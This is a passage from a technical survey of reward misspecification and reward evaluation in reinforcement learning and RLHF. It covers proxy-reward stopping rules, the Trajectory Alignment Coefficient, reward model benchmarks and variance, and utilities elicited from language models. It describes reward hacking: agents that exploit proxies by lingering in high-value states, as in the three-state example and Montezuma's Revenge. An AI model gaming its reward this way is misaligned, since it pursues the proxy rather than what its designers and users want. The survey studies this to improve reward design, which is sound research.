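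If progress slows steadily, as it does on the steepest route, no other stopping point on the path has a better worst case over all true rewards within θ of the proxy. The rule prevented a drop in every experiment. But it stops the agent as soon as any reward that might be the true one could fall, and most of those rewards would have continued to rise. On average, the agent lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward by stopping early, depending on the type and size of the environment. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a drop is essential. The rule also requires an upper limit on θ, for example from expert judgements of the true reward. If the real angle is larger than this limit, the agent may do as badly as it would without the rule.

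*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives a similar trade-off that depends on the agent's capability. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy does worse than an agent that knows nothing about the true reward, unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about that reward. But for any smaller amount of information, some proxy gives better results than the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

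### Means treated as ends

People often choose something because of what it leads to, and a characteristic error of proxies learned from them is to reward it as if they wanted it for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a small error of this kind can produce the worst possible policy.

The example has three states. The agent receives a reward of 0 in a common state, −1 in an intermediate state and a large reward M in a goal state. It can stay in the intermediate state as long as it likes, but it returns from the goal state to the common state after one step. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy always tries to move to the next state and receives an average reward of about 0.97 per step.

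Suppose a proxy equals the true reward except that it gives 5 for the intermediate state instead of −1. Under the proxy, moving on earns about 1.03 per step and staying in the intermediate state earns 5, so an agent that optimises the proxy stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get. Yet the correlation between the two rewards over the best policy's visits is about 0.998.

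The bound for correlated proxies permits this outcome because the best policy spends less than 1 per cent of its time in the intermediate state. If the designer takes the best policy as the reference and uses the exact correlation, the χ² penalty for staying there is about 5.9. This exceeds the gain of 4.0 in proxy reward, so it would prevent the hack. But if the designer overestimated the correlation as 0.9995, the penalty would be only 3.1, less than the gain. When the proxy is very accurate on ordinary behaviour, the guarantee depends on tiny differences in a correlation that nobody can measure without the true reward.

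Marklund and colleagues formalise the error by treating the proxy as a mixture of (1 − β) times the true reward and β times the value of the state. That value is the total reward, relative to the long-run average, that an optimal agent can expect from the state onwards. In the numerical example, a β of just over 2 per cent is enough to make the agent stay in the intermediate state. Any β above zero has the same effect if M is large enough and ε small enough. Potential shaping can also reward an agent for reaching a valuable state, but unlike the mixture, it subtracts that reward when the agent leaves, so the agent gains nothing by lingering or returning.

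Standard reward learning can produce this error even with unlimited data. Suppose people judge a stretch of behaviour by its rewards plus the value of the state in which it ends, while the algorithm assumes that they consider only the rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the data compare single moves from the same state and link all the states, the reward with the lowest training loss equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, optimising this learned reward gives the worst average reward for every ε below 1, provided that M is slightly larger than 1 when ε is small. The error comes from the assumed model of human choice, so it can remain even when the data cover every state. When the data compare longer stretches, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value.

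The danger is greatest where the agent cannot often revisit high-reward states but can stay in high-value states that give less reward than average. Marklund and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent must climb a ladder to reach a key. Completing the level ends the game, but the agent can return to the top rung any number of times. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues do not claim that learned rewards like this are exact mixtures of reward and value, and they leave a more general theorem for later work.

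## The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient and human rankings

EPIC and STARC compare a reward with a true reward, and the stopping rule for proxies requires a limit on the distance between the two. Outside benchmarks, developers rarely have a true reward or such a limit. The person whose preferences matter usually can't write a reward function, but they can watch two recordings of an agent and say which is better. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures how well a reward function reproduces such judgements. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposed it for projects in which a reinforcement learning practitioner writes the reward and a domain expert knows what the agent should do. Knox and MacGlashan had already described ways to detect when a reward conflicts with a person's preferences without using a true reward, but their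 methods give only a yes-or-no answer.

### From rankings to a score

The expert first compares pairs of trajectories and says for each pair which is better, or that they are equally good. A program then calculates the return of each trajectory under the reward function and orders the same pairs by return. The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a measure of rank correlation that dates from 1945, applied to the two sets of answers:

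TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the expert order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the expert. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Suppose an expert has compared ten pairs, and the reward orders eight of them the same way and reverses two, with no ties. The score is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Without ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus one, so it carries the same information as the pairwise accuracy that developers often report for language models' reward models. A score of 0 means the reward agrees with the expert on half the pairs, as random guessing would on average.

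If the reward instead gives equal returns in the two pairs it got wrong, the score is 8/√(10 × 8), or about 0.89. Counting each tie as half right would give an accuracy of 0.9 and a score of 0.8. Tau-b therefore penalises ties less than half credit would, which favours rewards that fail to distinguish trajectories, such as one that gives a large bonus for success and nothing otherwise.

The expert can skip some pairs and can also compare gambles between trajectories. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward gives a return of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a safe drive and a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The reward's ranking differs from theirs on this pair and matches it on the other five, for a score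 of (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. If the expert had compared only the three certain outcomes, the score would have been 1.

### Changes of reward that leave the score fixed

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant never changes the coefficient. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it either if the trajectories are endless. Potential shaping preserves the order of two trajectories that start in the same state, or of two gambles with the same distribution of starting states. Muslimani and colleagues prove that every potential shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if and only if all compared pairs meet this condition.

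Otherwise shaping can reverse the order of a pair. In the two-state example, staying in state 2 ranks above shuttling from state 1 under R_A, but below it under the shaped version of R_A.

These results assume infinite trajectories, but people can only watch finite ones. In a recording of n steps, shaping leaves a remainder of γⁿΦ(sₙ), which depends on where the recording ends. After 200 steps with γ = 0.99, the remainder is still 13 per cent of the final potential. Adding a constant to every reward can also reorder recordings of different lengths. S′-redistribution can change the score too, because it changes the returns of individual trajectories, but it has no effect if the expert compares the full range of outcomes that different policies produce.

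### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues first tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners in Hungry-Thirsty, a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and chose which of two reward functions fitted it better. They did this with the reward functions alone, with the coefficients added, and with the coefficients and a plot of the rankings added.

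Participants chose the reward that led to better policies 65 per cent of the time without help, 93 per cent with the coefficients and 95 per cent with both the coefficients and the plot. Both improvements were statistically significant. Reported mental workload fell from 3.19 to below 2 on a seven-point scale. Participants also took about half as long with the coefficients, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The comparison also leaves out the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

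The set-up favoured the coefficient. The "expert" ranking and the criterion for a correct choice were both based on the number of time steps without hunger, so the higher coefficient was a strong hint about the answer. The choices were also clear-cut. In 11 of the 12 pairs of rewards, policies trained on the worse one avoided hunger for fewer than two steps on average, while those trained on the better one avoided it for about 30 to 50. The study supports the coefficient as an aid to reading reward functions, which people find hard, but provides little evidence on whether it helps someone write one.

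### Tuning a reward for Lunar Lander

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a second study, in which eleven practitioners wrote a reward function for Lunar Lander by setting its eight weights. Lunar Lander is a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips, of which participants saw 15. All participants could see the returns their current weights gave to both clips in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient.

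The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward and recorded how often they landed on the pad. On average, agents landed there 63 per cent of the time when the participant had seen the coefficient and 20 per cent when the participant had not. Participants who saw the coefficient also reported about 30 per cent less workload. The p-values were 0.042 for landings and 0.018 for workload, both from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double both values, and the one for landings would then be above the usual 0.05 threshold.

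The individual results reveal how much depends on a few people.

| Coefficient of final reward | Participant saw the coefficient | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | No | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.64 | No | 99% |
| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |

The 20 per cent average comes from one participant who succeeded almost completely and four who failed completely. If one of those four had succeeded, the difference would not have been significant. The study is therefore encouraging but weak evidence that the coefficient leads to better rewards.

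The table also suggests that low and high scores predict performance. The three rewards below 0.5 never produced a landing on the pad, and the three at 0.75 or above produced landings in most attempts. Scores between 0.6 and 0.73 barely predict performance. Lunar Lander's standard reward scores only 0.62, yet agents trained on it always landed on the pad. The reward that scores 0.73 gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It agrees well with the expert but gives an agent little guidance while it is learning. Part of the mismatch also arises because some of the expert's preferences have no bearing on the landing rate. When both clips ended in failure, for example, the expert preferred a quick crash to one after a long hover that wasted fuel.

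### Soft-TAC, a version for training

Participants changed their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it. To avoid this labour, Muslimani and colleagues developed Soft-TAC, which lets an algorithm adjust the reward to raise the score. The coefficient itself is unsuitable for gradient-based training because it is a step function. A small change in a reward usually reverses no pair, so the algorithm gets no indication of which way to move. Soft-TAC replaces the steps with a smooth curve:

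Soft-TAC = average of y · tanh(α[G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)]).

Here y is 1 if the person prefers trajectory τ₁ and −1 if they prefer τ₂, G is the return under the learned reward, and α sets the steepness of the curve. If there are no ties, the average approaches the coefficient as α grows, because each correctly ordered pair contributes almost 1 and each reversed pair almost −1. The training loss is 1 minus Soft-TAC.

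The usual alternative is the cross-entropy loss, which fits the Bradley–Terry model. For a pair in the wrong order, that loss grows in proportion to the gap in return, so one mislabelled pair can affect the reward as much as several correct ones. The Soft-TAC loss levels off instead, so pairs that are badly wrong have almost no effect on the reward. This helps if the label is a mistake, but it also makes the algorithm slow to correct a reward that ranks correctly labelled pairs in the wrong order by a large gap.

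Muslimani and colleagues prove two theorems for the limit as α goes to infinity. The first assumes that the labels contain no errors and that the model can represent a reward that orders every pair correctly. The rewards with the lowest loss are then exactly those that order every pair as the person does. This follows almost directly from the definition, since in the limit the loss on each pair is 0 if the reward orders it correctly and 2 if it doesn't.

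The second theorem allows errors in the labels, and the error rate can vary from pair to pair as long as it stays below one half. The best reward is then the same as it would be with perfect labels. The proof uses the fact that the losses for the two possible labels always add up to 2. If the loss with the correct label is L and the label is wrong with probability η, the expected loss is

(1 − η)L + η(2 − L) = (1 − 2η)L + 2η.

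Because 1 − 2η is positive, a reward that brings L to zero for every pair also minimises the expected loss with noisy labels. If no such reward exists, the noise can change which reward is best, because the factor 1 − 2η gives noisier pairs less weight.

The experiments depart from these assumptions. They use α = 1, and the rewards learned in Lunar Lander scored between 0.81 and 0.88, so none ordered all pairs correctly. The theorem also applies to an unlimited supply of comparisons, whereas the mistakes in a finite set may not average out.

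### Results in four simulators

The table compares agents trained on rewards from the two losses. For Reacher, a simulated arm, and Hopper, a one-legged robot, the preferences came from ratings by six or seven people per task. The last three rows cover the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers tried to produce fast, aggressive and timid driving.

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Simulator's standard reward |
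|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher, return (higher is better) | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, return (higher is better) | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Fast driving, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |
| Aggressive driving, collisions | 24.1 | 19.0 | 9.3 |
| Timid driving, collisions | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

Soft-TAC did better than cross-entropy in every row of the table, but only the difference in lap time is statistically significant. In Reacher, where the p-value was 0.055, agents trained with Soft-TAC did better for six of the seven raters. In the first three tasks, agents trained with either loss did far worse than those trained with the standard reward. In Gran Turismo, the aggressive agents trained with Soft-TAC also left the track about twice as often as those trained with cross-entropy, a significant difference, but they did not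 overtake more. For all methods, the researchers chose which saved policies to test by how well the policies displayed the intended style. The comparison is therefore fair, but the styles may look more distinct than they would in a typical training run.

The improvement in lap time had little to do with the coefficient. In that experiment, the algorithm learned only the weight for progress along the track, while the other weights stayed fixed. Training with cross-entropy produced a weight of about 0.5, and training with Soft-TAC produced one of about 7. Their coefficients were 0.965 and 0.97, a difference of at most a handful of the 1,429 pairs. The higher weight made speed matter much more relative to the rest of the reward, which changed the driving considerably but barely affected the ranking of recorded laps.

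Muslimani and colleagues list coefficients of about −0.27 for the timid rewards. If these were measured against the timid preferences, the rewards reversed more pairs than they ordered correctly, yet the agents still drove timidly.

### Which pairs, and by how much

The coefficient measures agreement only on the pairs the expert compared. The reward with a bonus for staying in state 1, which passed the held-out test, would also have a coefficient of 1 if no recording showed an agent staying there. Muslimani and colleagues therefore advise collecting recordings of clearly different behaviour, for example from agents at different stages of training or trained on different rewards. This makes the comparisons less likely to miss such a difference between rewards, but nobody has proved a regret bound for the coefficient.

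The score also becomes more precise with more comparisons. If the pairs are sampled independently, a score of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.25 with ten pairs and 0.04 with 400. In Hungry-Thirsty, Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 reward functions on 12 trajectories and again on 1,200. The two sets of scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.83, so roughly nine in ten pairs of reward functions would have the same order in both. With 25 trajectories instead of 12, the correlation was 0.93.

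The coefficient may need more preference data on larger tasks. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses it to filter candidate rewards before training. In tests with up to 400 preferences, it predicted success reliably only above a certain number of preferences. The main experiments collected ten preferences per round for at most four rounds, so the filter probably contributed little.

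More comparisons of the same kind do not show how strongly the expert prefers one trajectory to another. In the driving example, changing the return of a crash from −50 to −1 does not change the order of the four options or the score of 0.67. But driving has a higher expected return than staying parked only when the risk of a crash is below 17 per cent under the first reward, and below 91 per cent under the second. An expert could reveal this difference by comparing gambles with other odds, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, but none of the studies asked people to do this. The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight, so putting a crash and a safe drive in the wrong order lowers the score no more than doing so with two nearly identical laps.

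When a true reward is available, it can take the expert's place and rank any number of trajectories. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) evaluates learned rewards this way because training policies in its environments is resource-intensive, and because the coefficient covers all the trajectories instead of only those a trained policy produces. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) compares five methods on trajectories from training. The paper's own method scored highest on two of three simulated robots, with 0.72 and 0.63, but scored 0.60 on the third, where an older method scored 0.88. EPIC and STARC can also be used when the true reward is available, and unlike the coefficient, they account for the size of differences in reward.

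### Value systems across a society

Rankings can also be used to measure how far people agree with each other. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew et al., 2026) defines an agent's value system as a ranking of trajectories, with ties allowed. It assumes that people roughly agree on what each value means, such as safety or comfort, but differ in how much it matters to them. Each value therefore has one reward function for the whole society, and a weighted average of these rewards determines an agent's value system. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt et al., 2026) uses the same representation for individual agents. In one of its examples, agents choose routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's, and the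 weights are hard to learn because the values are correlated.

The distance between two value systems is their discordance, the share of pairs they order differently. Without ties, this equals (1 − TAC)/2. An algorithm sorts the agents into groups and learns one value system for each. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) introduced two measures to evaluate the result. Representativeness is 1 minus the average discordance between an agent and its group. Conciseness is the smallest discordance between any two groups, so it is low if two groups have nearly the same value system.

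The 2026 study of societies tested the method on simulated agents with known weights. In a firefighting task, 15 agents had five different ways of weighing professional practice against saving lives above all else. The algorithm found four or five groups, with a representativeness of 0.97 and a conciseness of 0.05. In a driving task with 28 agents and 14 different weightings of achievement, safety and comfort, it found four to six groups, with a representativeness of 0.91 and a conciseness of 0.04. The average driver disagreed with their own group's value system on 9 per cent of pairs, while the two most similar groups disagreed with each other on only 4 per cent, so the boundary between those two groups means little.

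An earlier version of the algorithm learned only from a fixed set of comparisons. In the firefighting task, its groups matched 91.5 per cent of their members' held-out preferences, equivalent to a coefficient of about 0.83, but policies trained on its rewards performed the task badly. The new version also asks agents to compare trajectories that its policies produce during training, and its policies came close to the best available for the agents' true weights.

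## Reward models and preferences of language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of a language model first train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses. The reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a number, gives a score r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. The developers then train the language model itself, which is the policy, to produce responses that score highly.

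With no true reward to compare against, developers usually use the rollout method, training a policy on the reward model and looking at what it writes, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes. The method has a further weakness here because the evaluation, like the training data, relies on human approval, so mistakes that people approved of in training are likely to pass the evaluation too. An easier check, and the most common in published work, is to count how often a reward model agrees with labelled comparisons.

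### What comparisons within a prompt determine

People who label data for reward models nearly always compare two responses to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that they prefer y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). Adding any function f(x) of the prompt to the reward leaves this difference unchanged, so even unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward only up to a function of the prompt.

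This ambiguity does no harm in training, because the policy chooses the response and not the prompt, so f(x) changes the expected reward of every policy by the same amount. Adding f(x) is a simple case of potential shaping, in which the prompt is the starting state and the response is a single action that ends the episode. By the same argument as in the policy-ordering theorem, two reward models rank all policies alike exactly when r₂(x, y) = a·r₁(x, y) + f(x), with the same positive a for every prompt. If a varied between prompts, the best response to each prompt would stay the same, but the two models could rank two imperfect policies differently.

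Suppose one reward model gives the two responses to each of two prompts scores of 1 and 2. Another gives scores of 1 and 2 on the first prompt and 11 and 12 on the second. Both models score the second response one point higher on each prompt. Yet the correlation between their scores is only 0.10, which corresponds to a Pearson distance of 0.67, close to the 0.71 expected of unrelated rewards. Subtracting each model's average score for each prompt turns both sets of scores into −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, and the correlation becomes 1.

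STARC's value-adjusted levelling does the same thing in this setting. Since no state follows the response, its formula reduces to r(x, y) minus the average score of a fixed policy's responses to x. Computing a STARC-style distance between two reward models therefore requires only a set of prompts, some sampled responses and both models' scores for them. The true reward is necessary only for measuring a model's distance from it.

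The term f(x) does matter when someone compares scores across prompts, as developers do when they also use reward models to filter training data. In the example above, a single cut-off of 5 would discard every response under the first model but keep both responses to the second prompt under the second model.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Accuracy is the share of labelled pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. It does not depend on f(x) but, like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, it does not measure the size of differences.

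*RewardBench* (2024) introduced a widely used test of this kind. Its prompts cover chat, reasoning and safety, and each comes with one chosen and one rejected response. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. The best averaged 84.1 per cent but scored only 66.3 per cent on following precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u".

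One of the six domains, Ties, also tests the size of score differences. Its questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several right answers. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Scores of 3.0 to 3.4 for the colours and at most 2.0 for anything else would pass. Scores of 1 to 5 for the colours and 0.5 for anything else would put right answers above wrong ones but fail the second condition. A reward model with those scores would push a policy towards the highest-scoring colour more strongly than towards a correct answer.

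Most of the labels come from checking answers for correctness, using programs, other language models or manual review. Malik and colleagues chose this over labels based on people's preferences because those are subjective. A high score is therefore evidence that a reward model recognises good answers by the benchmark's standards, but little evidence about whether it shares the values of any particular group of people. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests its judges on five of the benchmark's six domains, leaving out Ties, which doesn't fit its task of picking the best of four responses.

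### Accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

Testing whether accuracy predicts policy quality requires a true reward. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used reward models in its place. They trained ten from the same language model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each of the ten served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in true reward from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the true reward with the same settings.

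They optimised each reward in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, updates the language model's weights. The correlation between a proxy's accuracy on RewardBench data and the share of the gain it achieved was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality.

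These figures may be too favourable. Reversing labels at random produces random errors, but real reward models also make systematic ones. All ten models also started from the same language model, so the "true" reward shared any bias they inherited from it.

Wen and colleagues also modelled a proxy as the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Let q be the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the proxy. On average, a fraction q of any gain in proxy score is a gain in true reward. They computed the relation between q and accuracy numerically, but it also has a closed form, accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√q)/π. An accuracy of 60 per cent corresponds to a q of about 0.10, 75 per cent to 0.50 and 90 per cent to 0.90. Under this model, accuracy determines how much of the gain is real, but the experiments did not follow the curve closely. When one reward model served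 as the true reward, stronger best-of-n selection hardly ever lowered the true score, but with another it did so for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case.

Testing with five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's gain from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These increases are smaller than the variation between test sets. For PPO, the most informative pairs combined a very good response with a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy towards responses near the top of the quality range.

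Malik and colleagues tested many more reward models against real tasks. When 113 reward models chose among 16 responses, their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on seven tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. When 17 reward models were used for PPO, the benchmark separated only the poor ones from the rest. The policy started with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about 60, the level of a comparable model trained on the same preferences without a separate reward model.

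The match between the reward model and the policy mattered more. Performance dropped sharply when the two came from different base models, or when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. In these cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models brought little or no improvement. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

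Earlier evidence was even less favourable to accuracy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results of RLHF. An average score can also hide the errors that a policy will exploit. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), which compares reward models with other automatic measures of text quality, cites a finding that pessimistic evaluations, which test for a reward model's shortcomings, predict the performance of the model trained with it better than averages do.

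### Reward variance

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best available response. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through the reward variance, the variance of r(x, y) over the policy's responses to a prompt. It is half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses, so it is low when the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to write.

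In a simple policy with one adjustable parameter per response, training changes the parameter for y at a rate of

π(y | x) · [r(x, y) − average score for x],

where π(y | x) is the probability of the response. Suppose a policy gives a good answer half the time, a fair answer almost half the time and gibberish very rarely. A reward model with scores of 1, 0.99 and −1 ranks all three correctly, but the rate for the good answer is only 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025. Another gives 1, 0 and 2, so it gets two of the three pairs wrong by ranking gibberish first. Its rate for the good answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a hundred times as high. For a while the policy improves much faster under the worse reward model. With enough training, it ends up writing gibberish.

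Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount, measured by either the true reward or the reward model's score, is at least proportional to the average variance to the power of −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. For the simple kind of policy above, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. Which of two reward models works better can also depend on the initial policy, as they prove for the same kind of policy.

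Their main experiment used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, with an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's responses and responses from a public dataset. A sixth proxy was the true reward with smaller differences in reward between responses but the same ranking. They put all the rewards on a common scale, since multiplying a reward by 10 multiplies its variance by 100.

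| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, none | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with smaller differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
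| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. For accuracy, it was −0.28 on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on the dataset's. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Training on some of the proxies raised the true reward faster at first than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse.

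The correlations come from only six reward models, and the sixth was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rank the other five identically, so the experiment can't separate their effects among those five. The negative correlation for accuracy on the policy's own responses depends on the sixth model. The result shows, as Razin and colleagues claim, that accuracy is not enough, but it doesn't show that accuracy is a poor guide among reward models trained in the usual way.

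A second experiment used four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model to train with depended on the language model being trained. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it increased the reward it assigned the most. But because it was inaccurate, the true reward did not rise accordingly.

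A distance between rewards can leave out their variance. Averaged over prompts, the variance is the mean square of the centred reward, and STARC divides this size out when it normalises with a weighted L2 norm. Two reward models at distance zero can therefore still train a policy at different speeds. If they differ only in scale, the developer can compensate by adjusting the learning rate and the penalty for leaving the initial policy.

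### How far reward models agree with each other

Two reward models can be compared directly, without a true reward. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or word fragment, and each model's vocabulary contained about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. Because the prompt is fixed, f(x) does not affect the rankings.

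The rankings differed considerably, even between two models from the same developer. One, built on Google's Gemma 2, ranked variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope" highest and slurs and words for violence lowest. The other, built on Meta's Llama 3.2, ranked "freedom" above "love", and most of its lowest-ranked tokens were fragments of computer code. Both ranked some ordinary words for minority groups near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear disproportionately often in rejected training examples, and that training against harmful text has therefore taught the models to devalue the groups themselves.

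To compare the reward models with people, the researchers used data from a website where 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices between things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. The models scored more than 7,000 of the same items as answers to a similar question. The Kendall correlation averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. Ignoring ties, two reward models therefore agreed on about 78 per cent of pairs of items, and a reward model and the website's users agreed on about 65 per cent. People ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320. One model ranked "Sports bra" first, and five ranked "Unconditional love" first.

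The reward models therefore resembled each other more than they resembled these people, so agreement between reward models is weak evidence that they have learned what people want. But the human ranking is not a true reward. The website's users are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and they answered the vaguer question "Which do you rank higher?" Isolated words are also far from the responses that reward models normally score. Like EPIC with uniform coverage, the test gives answers that a policy would hardly ever produce the same weight as likely ones.

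Christian and colleagues also looked for what makes reward models similar. Models close together on the RewardBench leaderboard ranked answers more similarly, and sharing a base model seemed to increase the similarity a little, though this effect was not significant at the usual level when they included all four of their factors. Asking for the "worst" thing instead of the "best" did not simply reverse the rankings. Some answers, such as "depends", scored well on both questions.

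### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Developers train a language model towards the preferences in a reward model, but the trained model may express different ones. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the preferences that models express by asking them to choose between two outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They used 500 outcomes and 23 language models, all released before 2025. They usually asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders.

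They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome x has a normally distributed utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x preferred to y) = F( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This differs from the Bradley–Terry model mainly in the shape of the noise and in letting the noise vary between outcomes. Like those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the utilities are unique only up to a positive affine transformation.

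The fit was better for more capable models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble, fitted from choices that included it, was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. This suggests that the size of the differences between fitted utilities has some meaning beyond the order of the utilities, which matters for measuring agreement.

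Mazeika and colleagues compared models by the cosine similarity of their utilities, which is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of mean utilities. This measure makes sense only if the utilities are centred first, which makes it equal to the correlation. For example, utilities of (1, 2) and (2, 1) represent opposite preferences, but their similarity is 0.8 before centring and −1 after. Mazeika and colleagues found that the similarity between two models rose with their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and they suggest that overlapping training data cause this convergence.

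Such a similarity depends on the list of outcomes, just as an EPIC distance depends on coverage. If nearly everyone ranks most outcomes the same way, two models can have similar utilities and still disagree on the contested ones. When a language model imitated American politicians, the correlation was 0.98 between its versions of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 between its versions of Sanders and Donald Trump. The method can therefore at least detect large political differences.

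Convergence between models also doesn't imply agreement with people. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They inferred this by fitting a·ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is exp(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b. A difference of 2.3a gives a ratio of ten, so when a is small, small errors in the utilities can change the ratio a great deal.

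### The stability of elicited preferences

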